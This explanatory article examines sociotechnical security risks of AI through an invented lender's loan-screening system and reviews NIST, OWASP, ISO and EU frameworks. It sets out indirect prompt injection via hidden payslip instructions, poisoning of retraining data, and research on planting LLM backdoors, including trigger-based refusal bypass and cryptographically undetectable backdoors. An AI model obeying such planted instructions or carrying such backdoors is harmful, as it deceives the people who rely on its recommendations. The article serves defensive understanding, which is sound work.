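# Sociotechnical security risks of AI: how people, settings and opaque decisions are exploited

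## What makes a security risk of AI sociotechnical?

A security risk of AI is sociotechnical when an adversary can cause harm through the way an AI system interacts with its users and setting, with or without a technical breach. Organisations use AI systems to read and sort information and make recommendations, and people act on the results. An attacker who can influence what the system reads, or how much people rely on its output, may get the outcome they want without stealing a password or exploiting an unpatched server.

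The standard defence against attackers is technical hardening, which reduces vulnerabilities in software, models, data stores and networks through controls such as access limits, patching and filtering. AFCEA's *Securing Machine Learning Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, an opinion piece by the policy researcher Morgan Livingston, cites a 2020 audit which found that US Defense Department components and contractors had not fully applied even standard security controls to their AI work. But hardening protects only the technology. A loan officer or recruiter must still judge whether to believe its output, and an attacker can target that judgement too.

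### The model, the AI system and the people around it

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as a document into a summary. An AI system is a model together with the software, data, tools and interfaces through which people use it. A sociotechnical system is an AI system together with the people and organisations that act on its outputs, and the rules and incentives they work under.

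Writers on security do not consistently distinguish between the model, the AI system and the setting in which it is used. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "AI technology", "AI system" and "AI applications" interchangeably, and warns that "system" may also mean the wider organisation or social setting. What a test covers depends on which meaning is used. A tester who examines the model sends it inputs and scores the outputs. One who examines the AI system also looks at access rights, stored files and connected tools, but neither tester examines the person who acts on the result.

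Take an invented lender whose AI system reads 10,000 loan applications a month (the number is invented too). An application moves through it like this:

1. The applicant fills in a form and uploads documents: payslips, bank statements, a letter from an employer, perhaps a note about a gap in earnings.
2. Software turns the documents into text and passes them to a language model, together with the lender's instructions and credit policy.
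3. The model returns a recommendation to approve, decline or refer the case for closer study.
4. With it comes an explanation of a few sentences, such as "steady salary, low existing debt".
5. A loan officer reads the recommendation and the explanation, and decides. The officer can open the original documents but does not have to.
6. A log stores the documents, the recommendation, the explanation and the officer's decision.
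7. An applicant who gets a refusal receives the reasons and may appeal, and a second officer then looks at the file.

The lender bought the model from another company, so the lender is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, rather than the one that built the model. The AI system includes everything from the upload page to the log. The sociotechnical system also includes the officers, their targets, the credit policy, the applicants and the appeal. The officers' time is part of it too, because 10,000 applications a month is about 500 every working day.

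### The vocabulary of attack

Security specialists traditionally defend three properties of an information system. For the lender, confidentiality means that only authorized people can see an applicant's bank statements. Integrity means that nobody can improperly alter the records, the model or the recommendations. Availability means that the officers can get a recommendation when they need one. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a threat involves an undesirable event that can affect one of these properties.

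A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat become real, such as an upload page that accepts text no human reader would see. The attack surface is all the points at which an adversary can influence a system. Khlaaf traces it along the data's whole path: collection, processing by software, use by the model, and the point where an outside system or user receives the output and acts on it. On this account, the lender's attack surface extends beyond the officer's screen to what the officer does with the output.

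A trust boundary is a line that data or requests should not cross without a check. The upload page is an obvious one, where most lenders would scan files for malicious code. Another lies between the text of a document and the instructions the model follows. A third lies between the recommendation and the decision, where the officer is the only check.

The main technical attacks on AI are evasion, data poisoning, model extraction and prompt injection. In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues mention changes to images that made a model classify stop signs as speed limit signs. In data poisoning, the attacker alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's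 answers to work out or copy the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker sends a language model a message written to override its instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else, so the attacker doesn't need an account. Vassilev and colleagues index this attack under availability, integrity and privacy, which means that an attacker may use a planted instruction to disrupt a service, manipulate its output or get data out of it.

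### Safety, security and the manipulated decision

Khlaaf wrote the 2023 report for the security firm Trail of Bits, partly to stop AI developers from using the words "safety" and "security" loosely. In the engineering sense the report defends, safety means preventing a system from harming its environment (people, nature and assets), while security means preventing the environment, often an adversary in it, from harming the system. Safety engineers therefore begin with hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and rate each by the probability and severity of that harm. Security engineers begin with threats and ask what an attacker could compromise.

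The mix-up has practical consequences. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, as Khlaaf points out, "red teaming" has come to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs. A developer can therefore report a thorough red-teaming exercise in the AI sense even if no one has tested whether its staff would notice an attack.

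A manipulated decision can be both a security and a safety problem. Suppose a loan applicant hides a line in a payslip telling the model to recommend approval, the model does so, and the officer signs. This is a security problem because an outsider has compromised the integrity of the system's output. It is also a safety problem because it harms people and assets. The lender may lose the money it pays out or, if the applicant used a stolen identity, the person whose identity was stolen is left with a debt. Khlaaf allows for this overlap, noting that a threat can count as a kind of hazard and that a safety assessment can often include a threat model.

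If a lender assigns security and safety to separate teams, both can easily miss the case. The security team looks for an intrusion and finds none, because the applicant used the upload page normally. The safety team measures errors on a sample of honest applications, which contains no such payslip.

The safety method is weakest at estimating probability. One example in Khlaaf's report rates a hazard as "occasional" if its probability lies between one in a thousand and one in ten. If the lender applied that band to single applications, it would expect between 10 and 1,000 bad cases among the hypothetical 10,000 a month. That range is already wide, and it makes sense only if the cases occur roughly by chance. Khlaaf objects to borrowing methods from hardware safety for this reason, since worn parts fail at random, at a rate engineers can measure, while software fails systematically because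 of its design. An adversary makes the problem worse, because someone who finds one payslip that works will send it again. The error rate on last year's honest applicants is then a poor predictor of next month's losses.

The label also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the boundary encloses only the AI system, the loan officer is part of the environment, and a wrong loan is a safety failure. In the sociotechnical view, the boundary encloses the whole lender, so the officer is a component and deceiving the officer is an attack on the system's integrity.

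### From coal mines to loan officers

The wider sense of "sociotechnical" comes from research on coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, published *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, a study of mines that had brought in mechanised "longwall" working. According to Psych Safety's summary, the new method broke up small self-organising teams on which output and safety had depended. Trist and Bamforth concluded that managers have to design the technical and social sides of work together. *The Evolution of Socio-technical Systems* (Trist, 1981) later set out three levels of analysis: the immediate work system, the whole organisation, and society at large. For the lender, these would be the officer's desk, the company and the credit market.

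The miners had no adversary, but at the end of the 1990s Anne Adams and Angela Sasse brought the same way of looking at work into computer security, where departments tended to regard staff as careless by nature. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) drew on 139 questionnaires about password habits, about half of them from one technology company, and on interviews with 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share could be higher. The interviews showed that a rule meant to raise security had lowered it, because staff who were forced to change passwords every month mixed up the similar ones they chose (name1, name2, name3) and so put them on paper.

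The sample was small and lopsided, so the figure of one half is weak evidence. The mechanism is more persuasive, because the staff described it themselves and because staff at the construction firm, who could see the threats around them, were by contrast very careful with their own passwords. One interviewee used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed for any trouble. This matters for any organisation that relies on a log. The lender's log, for example, shows which account approved a loan, but the lender has to assume that the right person was using it.

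Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, brought incentives into the analysis in 2001. His paper *Why Information Security is Hard* argued that insecurity owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to weak technology, and its main example was banking. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system does not bear the losses if it fails. A comparison of four countries cannot rule out other differences between them as the cause, but the general rule is still persuasive.

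The rule predicts that a lender will look for manipulated approvals, because they lose it money, but will have much less reason to look for manipulated refusals, which harm the applicant. Livingston's piece for AFCEA adds a disincentive specific to machine learning. After a poisoning attack, the owner has to gather and clean new data and retrain the model, and the expense makes it tempting to leave the model as it is.

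Kroll, Michael and Thaw (2021), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity via Artificial Intelligence*, applied this tradition to AI. They ask decision makers to treat AI deployments as "rich sociotechnical systems rather than mere technical tools", with people and policies among the components. They argue that an organisation can delegate authority to a machine but not responsibility. The officer and the lender therefore answer for the loan, however little they saw of the reasoning. They also argue that people affected by an automated decision need a way to challenge it outside the automated rules, and the appeal serves this purpose. The article offers a framework and reports no experiment. Its best illustration is the mass compromise of Microsoft Exchange mail servers, in which even organisations that followed the standard procedure and installed the fix immediately were at high risk.

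As a rough test, a security risk is sociotechnical if the attack's success depends on what the people using the system do. The doctored payslip works only if a loan officer acts on the recommendation, whereas a thief who copies the lender's database through an unpatched server succeeds whatever the officers do. Without such a test, the term could cover every security risk, since people run every computer. Sociotechnical risks are much older than AI, and Kroll and colleagues hold that AI leaves the fundamentals of security in place but changes which attacks are practical. Their example is the mother's maiden name, long a favourite security question. In most of the United States it was always a matter of public record, so it protected accounts only as long as looking it up took effort.

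### Three openings that need no break-in

The lender's first vulnerability is the uploaded document, because it lets strangers submit text that a model then reads. An applicant may hide instructions in a file, or learn which phrases in an employer's letter are associated with approvals and have a friend write them. A virus scan at the upload page detects neither, since both are only text.

With some 500 files arriving each working day, the officers will be tempted to accept the machine's output instead of checking it themselves, a tendency called automation bias. Kroll and colleagues note that operators lose touch with the details of a task once a machine does it, and that poorly designed automation can also overload them. An attacker can exploit this without speaking to an officer. It may be enough that the explanation sounds ordinary and the file arrives when the queue is longest. If nobody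 at the lender can find out why the model gave a file a favourable result (a problem called opacity), the officer also has little to check the explanation against.

The last opening is the process of refusals and appeals. Each refusal comes with reasons, and an honest applicant might respond by paying off a credit card and trying again. Changing one's data or conduct to get a better decision from an automated system is called strategic adaptation. A fraud ring can do the same with fifty applications at once, comparing the reasons until it knows what gets an application approved. If the lender retrains the model on past loans, the ring can also influence what the model learns. Kroll and colleagues describe an adversary who sends a mail system large numbers of legitimate messages until the system treats the sender as trusted, then sends malicious links. Against a lender, the ring could take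 out many small loans through applicants whose files share some feature, and repay them all on time, so that the next version of the model learns to treat that feature as safe.

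## What do current security frameworks cover, and what do they miss?

Security frameworks extensively cover keeping intruders out of an AI system, and the newer ones also describe hidden instructions and staff who trust a machine too much. They give much less guidance on testing whether these factors can combine to produce a wrong decision, such as when a hurried loan officer relies on a model's reading of a stranger's document.

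### What the frameworks ask for

The broadest is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, voluntary guidance published in 2024. It lists outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation compares the outcomes it achieves with those it wants, then chooses how to close the gap. At the lender, "protect" would include limiting who can open applicants' bank statements, and "detect" would include noticing that someone had copied them.

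*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts this framework to AI. The draft covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attackers who use AI. For each outcome, it adds AI-specific considerations and a proposed priority, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. The summary also suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat the Profile as a benchmark, although it is not binding. In March 2026, NIST still listed only the preliminary draft from December 2025. It had planned a fuller public draft for 2026.

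An organisation still has to turn outcomes into controls. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 catalogues about a thousand controls and refinements for this purpose. NIST is also developing "control overlays" to help organisations choose and adapt the controls that matter most for AI, according to Megas and colleagues. Its 2026 draft on AI data centres focuses more on infrastructure, covering access, management, computation and storage, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*.

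Other documents describe attacks instead of defences. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They released a draft successor in November 2026. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which use tools to carry out tasks. The taxonomy supplies a vocabulary for other standards, so an organisation can use it to name an attack but can't comply with it.

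MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, from reconnaissance to final impact, and includes case studies. A security team can trace a likely attack through these stages and identify where they would detect it. The final stage includes harm outside the system, such as financial loss and injury to users.

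OWASP, a foundation best known for its list of common web vulnerabilities, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and includes overreliance under "misinformation", which ranks ninth. In one of the list's scenarios, which closely resembles the doctored payslip, a job applicant splits a malicious instruction across a CV, and the model that screens candidates recommends the applicant regardless of what the CV shows. OWASP's separate list for AI agents includes an entry on attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent.

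Organisations can seek certification under two international standards, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation sets up an information security management system. It defines the system's scope, assesses the risks, selects controls from the standard's annex of 93 or from other sources, justifies its selection and audits itself. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI and adds an assessment of how an AI system may affect individuals and society. A certificate confirms that the management process exists and works, but it doesn't show that a particular attack would fail.

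Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these frameworks with the force of law. It requires high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and the article mentions data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Article 14 separately requires human oversight. The security duty falls on the system's provider, and a lender that builds its own system around a bought model may count as a provider.

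The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

### One lender, one catalogue

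NIST's SP 800-53 is a fair test of current frameworks because the AI overlays will draw on it and because it includes controls on staff as well as machines. The table assumes that the invented lender has put every relevant control in place and that each one works as intended. The codes are NIST's, and the results are an interpretation of the catalogue, since nobody has run the attacks.

| Attack on the lender | Closest control | Likely result |
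|---|---|---|
| Log in with an officer's stolen password | Multi-factor authentication (IA-2) | Mostly stopped |
| Break in through an unpatched server | Flaw remediation (SI-2) | Stopped once the fix is installed |
| Upload a file that carries malware | Malicious code protection (SI-3) | Mostly stopped |
| Alter past loan records before the model is retrained | Access enforcement (AC-3), integrity checks (SI-7) | Stopped or noticed |
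| Hide an instruction to the model in a payslip | Input validation (SI-10) | Often passes |
| Have a friend write an employer's letter in phrases that win approval | None | Passes |
| Compare the reasons given for fifty applications | System monitoring (SI-4) | Passes unless the accounts look linked |
| Take out and repay small loans to influence the next model | Integrity checks (SI-7) | Passes |

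The controls stop the single attacks that could do the most damage. A thief with access to the server could copy the files of all 10,000 people who apply in a month, whereas an applicant who doctors a payslip gets one loan. So the lender still needs hardening, even though it doesn't cover everything.

Input validation comes closest to covering this attack. NIST's catalogue explicitly aims this control at injection attacks, and calls for organisations to screen inputs before an interpreter can run them as commands. That works well for an income field that should contain a number, but an employer's letter may contain almost any sentence, so the lender has no rule that separates a valid letter from a malicious one. A scanner could catch crude attempts by looking for white text on a white background or comparing a document's visible text with its hidden text, but it would miss an instruction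 in ordinary black type.

The repaid loans are an even harder case. Every application was real and every repayment happened, so an integrity check would correctly find no tampering. But the records are a misleading sample of how future borrowers will behave.

The catalogue's controls on staff offer limited protection against manipulated recommendations. Training against social engineering prepares an officer for a caller who asks for a password, but a manipulated recommendation comes from the lender's own system and looks like the other 500 that day. The catalogue also includes separation of duties, but a second officer who reads the same recommendation and explanation may repeat the first officer's mistake. The best defence against the friend's letter is to call the employer. Lenders have long done this to prevent fraud, so the fraud department may already have a control that the security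 team has never listed.

### The assumptions behind technical hardening

The attacks that pass have something in common. They break assumptions that serve well for ordinary software.

Security hardening usually aims to protect information, and ISO/IEC 27001 defines risk through the loss of its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A lender also needs good decisions, and it can make a bad loan using files that are private, available and unchanged since the applicant sent them. *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, MeriTalk's report on a NIST workshop, likewise says that a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions. The lender can't check an AI system's loan recommendation the way it checks a stored record, because there is no earlier copy of the correct recommendation to compare it with. This difficulty remains even if "integrity"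 is extended to cover recommendations.

Defenders also expect an attack to involve something the attacker had no permission to do, but the applicant with the doctored payslip has permission to upload it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a report on the same May 2026 workshop of more than 400 participants, notes that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. Under Article 15, a court could well treat the hidden instruction as the act of an "unauthorised third party", because an applicant may submit documents but has no right to rewrite the system's output. It would be harder to say the same of someone who has merely learned which phrases get a better result from the model, since that person exploits no vulnerability in the usual sense.

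Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. For years attackers typed database commands into web forms, and programmers largely solved the problem by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model receives the lender's instructions and the applicant's payslip as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where the payslip begins and ends and train the model not to follow instructions inside it, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. OWASP considers it unclear whether any foolproof method of preventing prompt injection exists. A lender can reduce the risk further by limiting what the model receives, for instance to the salary figure, but then loses any other useful information in the document.

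Patching an AI system is less final than patching conventional software. When a supplier corrects a faulty line of code, the attack that relied on it stops working on every updated machine. If a filter blocks one hidden sentence, the model still tends to follow others like it, so the attacker can reword the sentence. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it presents as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. That policy is sensible even without the proof, but the lender can't use a result in logic to work out how often attacks will succeed or how much monitoring is enough.

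Finally, security reviews often examine components one at a time. *SoK* (2024), a survey of threats to AI systems made of several connected parts, warns that a critical vulnerability in one component can undo the security guarantees of the whole. At the lender, each part could pass its own review: the upload page accepts a valid file, the model summarises honest documents well, and the officer has completed the training. A loan could still go wrong because the model reads text in a file that the officer never opens.

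### Scoring a threat is not measuring harm

Security teams rank threats because they can't deal with all of them at once. DREAD, a scoring method developed at Microsoft, rates threats on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In one common version, the assessor scores each factor from 1 to 10 and averages the scores.

Suppose a security analyst at the lender scores the hidden instruction, using marks invented for this example. It is easy to repeat (10), easy to carry out (9), fairly easy to discover (5) and affects one user at a time (1). If the officers read every original document and catch the trick, the damage is 1 and the average is 5.2. If they approve whatever the system recommends, the damage is 10 and the average is 7.0. The damage rises from almost nothing to the maximum, but the average rises by only 1.8 points because the other four marks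 don't measure damage.

Khlaaf argues against using threat scores such as DREAD to measure harm, based on her distinction between safety and security. A threat score rates an attack on a system, but harm to people depends on where and how an organisation uses that system. The same hidden instruction is a nuisance in a system that sorts office mail and serious in one that decides mortgage applications. DREAD's "affected users" rating also understates harm that happens to one person at a time. A manipulated refusal affects one applicant, so each refusal scores low, even if there have been two hundred of them.

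The standard alternative, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), has similar trouble. It rates the severity of software flaws, largely by their effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) identifies gaps in how CVSS handles AI and proposes AI-specific measures of impact and scores that change over time. *SoK* calls for scores based on the sensitivity of the asset and the capabilities an attacker needs. Such scores would at least reflect that an attacker needs only a loan application to carry out the payslip attack.

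*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025), a newer proposal, goes further into the model's reasoning. It calculates a score by multiplying three factors and normalising the product, and reports validating its approach in 12,180 controlled experiments. That many trials can make an estimate of the AI system's weakness more precise, but the score describes only the AI system and its mitigations. The lender would need a separate estimate of how often its officers act on a bad recommendation.

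Scores are still useful. A lender with twenty unpatched flaws and time to fix five has to choose which to fix first, and a rough ranking is better than none. But a score is not an estimate of how many people will suffer or how badly.

### An audit of three frameworks

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much AI frameworks leave out. They examined the playbook for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) toolkit on AI and data protection, and ALTAI, a European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They reported 136 security concerns, and the abstract states that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed.

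Five researchers read the three documents line by line and recorded a "concern" wherever following a recommendation as written could weaken an organisation's security. They scored each concern by multiplying its probability (1 to 5) by its severity (1 to 4). Four industry experts then reviewed a selection weighted towards the worst concerns, and a finding stood only if at least three of them agreed with it.

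The paper defines its headline percentage as the share of recorded concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high, which differs from what the abstract suggests. Each concern is a fault the researchers found in the framework's text. They did not start from a list of known risks and count how many the framework handles, and they did not attack any AI system.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The discussion section gives NIST's percentage as 56.41%, and one table swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI. The last column here shows a third set of percentages, calculated from the ratings in the paper's detailed sections.

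| Framework | Concerns | Published share rated high or extremely high | Share calculated from the listed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST playbook | 78 | 69.23% | 62.8% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 75.00% | 60.7% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 80.00% | 63.3% |

Madhavan and colleagues may have used different cut-offs for the ratings and the percentages, which would explain the discrepancy. Either way, the gap between NIST and the ICO shrinks from the published figure of almost 11 points to half a point, so the ranking of the three frameworks deserves no weight.

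The readers agreed closely, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that trained readers find the same passages unclear, but it doesn't show that unclear passages lead to breaches. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the small panel, the subjective ratings and the assumption that an organisation applies each framework in isolation. They also accept that the authorities behind these frameworks never meant them as security standards, but object to organisations using them that way.

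Of the 136 concerns, 93 are caused by under-defined processes or ambiguous specifications, meaning that the text names a goal but not how to reach it. In an example that applies directly to the loan officer, NIST's playbook asks for "regular tracking" without giving a frequency or a method. The researchers warn that problems in how people and AI interact could therefore go unnoticed.

### Texts, methods and practice

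Current security frameworks do consider people. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023, calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature". It asks organisations to map the setting in which a system will work and to define how people will oversee it. According to Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), the Cyber AI Profile recommends that teams understand which business outcomes rely on AI, can assess AI decisions and can respond when the system errs. A lender that followed this guidance in spirit would study its loan officers as well as its servers. Together with OWASP's entries on overreliance and trust, the guidance covers most of what could go wrong at the loan officer's desk.

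The frameworks are at fault in how they divide the work. As Megas and colleagues note, the AI Risk Management Framework refers readers to NIST's cybersecurity frameworks for managing cybersecurity risk. A lender could reasonably give the AI framework to its safety team and the cybersecurity frameworks to its security team. Each team could then complete its own framework and still leave the doctored payslip to the other.

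The larger gap is in how to test compliance. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether the lender requires a second factor at login, but it is much less clear how to check that staff "can assess AI decisions". It may be enough for an officer to describe what information the model uses. Or the lender may need to slip doctored payslips into the queue without warning and count how many the officers catch. An officer could pass one test and fail the other, and the recommendation sets no pass mark for either.

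Some vagueness is deliberate and justified. NIST writes for hospitals and power companies as well as lenders, and a detailed test for payslips would be useless to most of them and soon out of date. Madhavan and colleagues want more specific rules, but they also call for research on how to balance precision and flexibility. The framework can stay general if someone else writes the test for lending. The Cybersecurity Framework already allows for this through the profiles NIST publishes for particular communities, including the financial sector.

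Practice also lags, though the evidence is thinner and partly old. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. The interviews predate the widespread use of language models, so the proportion may have changed considerably.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer, Besold and colleagues, 2024) compares research with practice more directly. It checks the six attacks that researchers study most against a survey of 271 practitioners about how their organisations use AI. All six attacks were possible in some real settings, but researchers often assumed that the attacker had information that outsiders rarely get. This gives the lender reason to worry less about an attacker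 who knows how the model works inside and more about one who only has the upload page. The survey covered people who work with AI professionally, so it is a poor guide to what happens among people who only receive the output.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for the field, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. Its top ten priorities include a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets, better sharing of information about incidents, permission systems for AI agents, and tamper-resistant hardware to protect a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). It also notes that available fixes often go unused because they cost too much, are hard to integrate or need capacity that organisations lack, which supports the view that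 improving the text of security frameworks would not be enough on its own.

Some of the agenda's authors stand to gain from it, and they disclose this at length. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments, and two of them co-founded it and hold equity. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second by cost-effectiveness. Another author co-founded a start-up that sells tools for overseeing AI agents. RAND, the research institute where several of the authors work, had independent reviewers check specifically for bias from these interests. Even with that safeguard, the high rank of services some of the authors sell is weak evidence that a lender should buy them.

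None of the agenda's ten most important priorities is about the people who act on an AI system's output. This probably has more to do with the agenda's focus on frontier AI than with commercial interest. A leading fear in frontier AI is that a hostile state will steal or sabotage a model, but a lender that rents its model has different problems.

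## How does opacity help an attacker?

Opacity helps an attacker because it leaves defenders with little to check a decision against. A lender that rents its model usually can't see what data the supplier trained it on, and its officers may not be able to tell why the model favoured an application. Someone who has tampered with the training data or an application can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. But opacity also makes it harder for attackers to learn how the system decides, so people disagree about how much an organisation should disclose.

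### Secrecy, lack of expertise and mismatch

*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) separates three causes of opacity in systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and loan qualification. An organisation may keep its method secret. The people who deal with the system may lack the expertise to understand it. Or the model may compute in a way that doesn't match how people reason, so that even an expert with full access can't follow it.

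Secrecy favours insiders. It prevents applicants and the public from inspecting the system, and it can do the same to a lender that rents its model, because the supplier may withhold the training data and weights. A dishonest employee of the supplier can tamper with the model knowing that customers can't inspect it, and a former loan officer can sell their knowledge of the credit policy to applicants. Secrecy also helps an attacker who causes refusals, because a rejected applicant who can't see how the system works will struggle to show that anything went wrong.

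Lack of expertise affects loan officers, managers and courts, and would remain even if the supplier published everything. An attacker gains when officers accept a technical-sounding explanation that they can't judge. Managers, too, may not know what to ask when a supplier assures them that it has tested the model for backdoors. The lender can at least reduce this problem by training its staff or hiring specialists.

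The mismatch between human reasoning and a model's computation makes tampering hard for anyone to detect, including the model's developers. A loan officer can read a rule such as "decline if debts exceed 40% of income" and notice if somebody changes the 40 to 90. A language model's recommendation is computed from billions of weights, and no single weight stands for a rule about debt. An attacker who changes the weights, directly or through the training data, therefore leaves no altered line for an investigator to find. The attacker doesn't need to understand the model, because they can find inputs that work by trial and error.

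### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Data poisoning exploits this mismatch, because training turns the attacker's examples into small changes spread across the weights. If the examples pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with a response the attacker has chosen, the model may learn a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests usually miss such backdoors because clean test data almost never contains the trigger.

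Developers train language models on vast quantities of public web text, which an attacker can add to. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, so large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. The other half, all at the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

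The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, the attacker would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length. A larger training set therefore doesn't dilute the poison much, and it gives the attacker more places to put it.

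The practical danger is less certain. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is easy to measure but useless to a fraudster, because the loan officer would see the nonsense on the screen. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and they say earlier findings on this are inconclusive. In a smaller experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The models tested were also far smaller than today's largest, and a backdoor that approves loans only in certain circumstances might need more poisoned documents.

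The lender's situation is closer to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular use. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. So a lender can't count on a long history of honest loans to outweigh a few hundred bad records. But the researchers could write each example and its answer freely, while a fraud ring that repays small loans to influence the next model has to create every record with real money. We can't tell from these experiments how many loans it would need.

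### A backdoor that tests cannot find

A supplier that trains the model has far more control than an outsider who poisons its data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The classifier is accurate on the bank's test data. The company then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them what tiny change to make, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, to guarantee approval.

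In the formal definition, the trainer produces a classifier *h* and a secret key. Someone with the key can take any application *x* and compute a very similar application *x′* that gets the opposite answer, so that *h(x′) = −h(x)*, where +1 might mean "approve" and −1 "decline". The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish *h* from an honestly trained classifier. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the classifier, so a search with unlimited time might still find the backdoor.

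The proof has separate versions for a tester who can only submit applications and one who can inspect the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues handle the first case with digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature and, if the signature is valid, gives whatever answer the attacker wants. The tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. This works for any model, provided that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

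A tester with access to the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. A backdoor that stays hidden even from this tester can be planted in models that use Random Fourier Features, a method that passes inputs through a layer of random weights and trains only the step after it. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. To distinguish this distribution from real randomness, an inspector would have to solve lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't do this efficiently. A bank could therefore audit the whole training run and still miss the backdoor, unless it also supplied or verified the random numbers.

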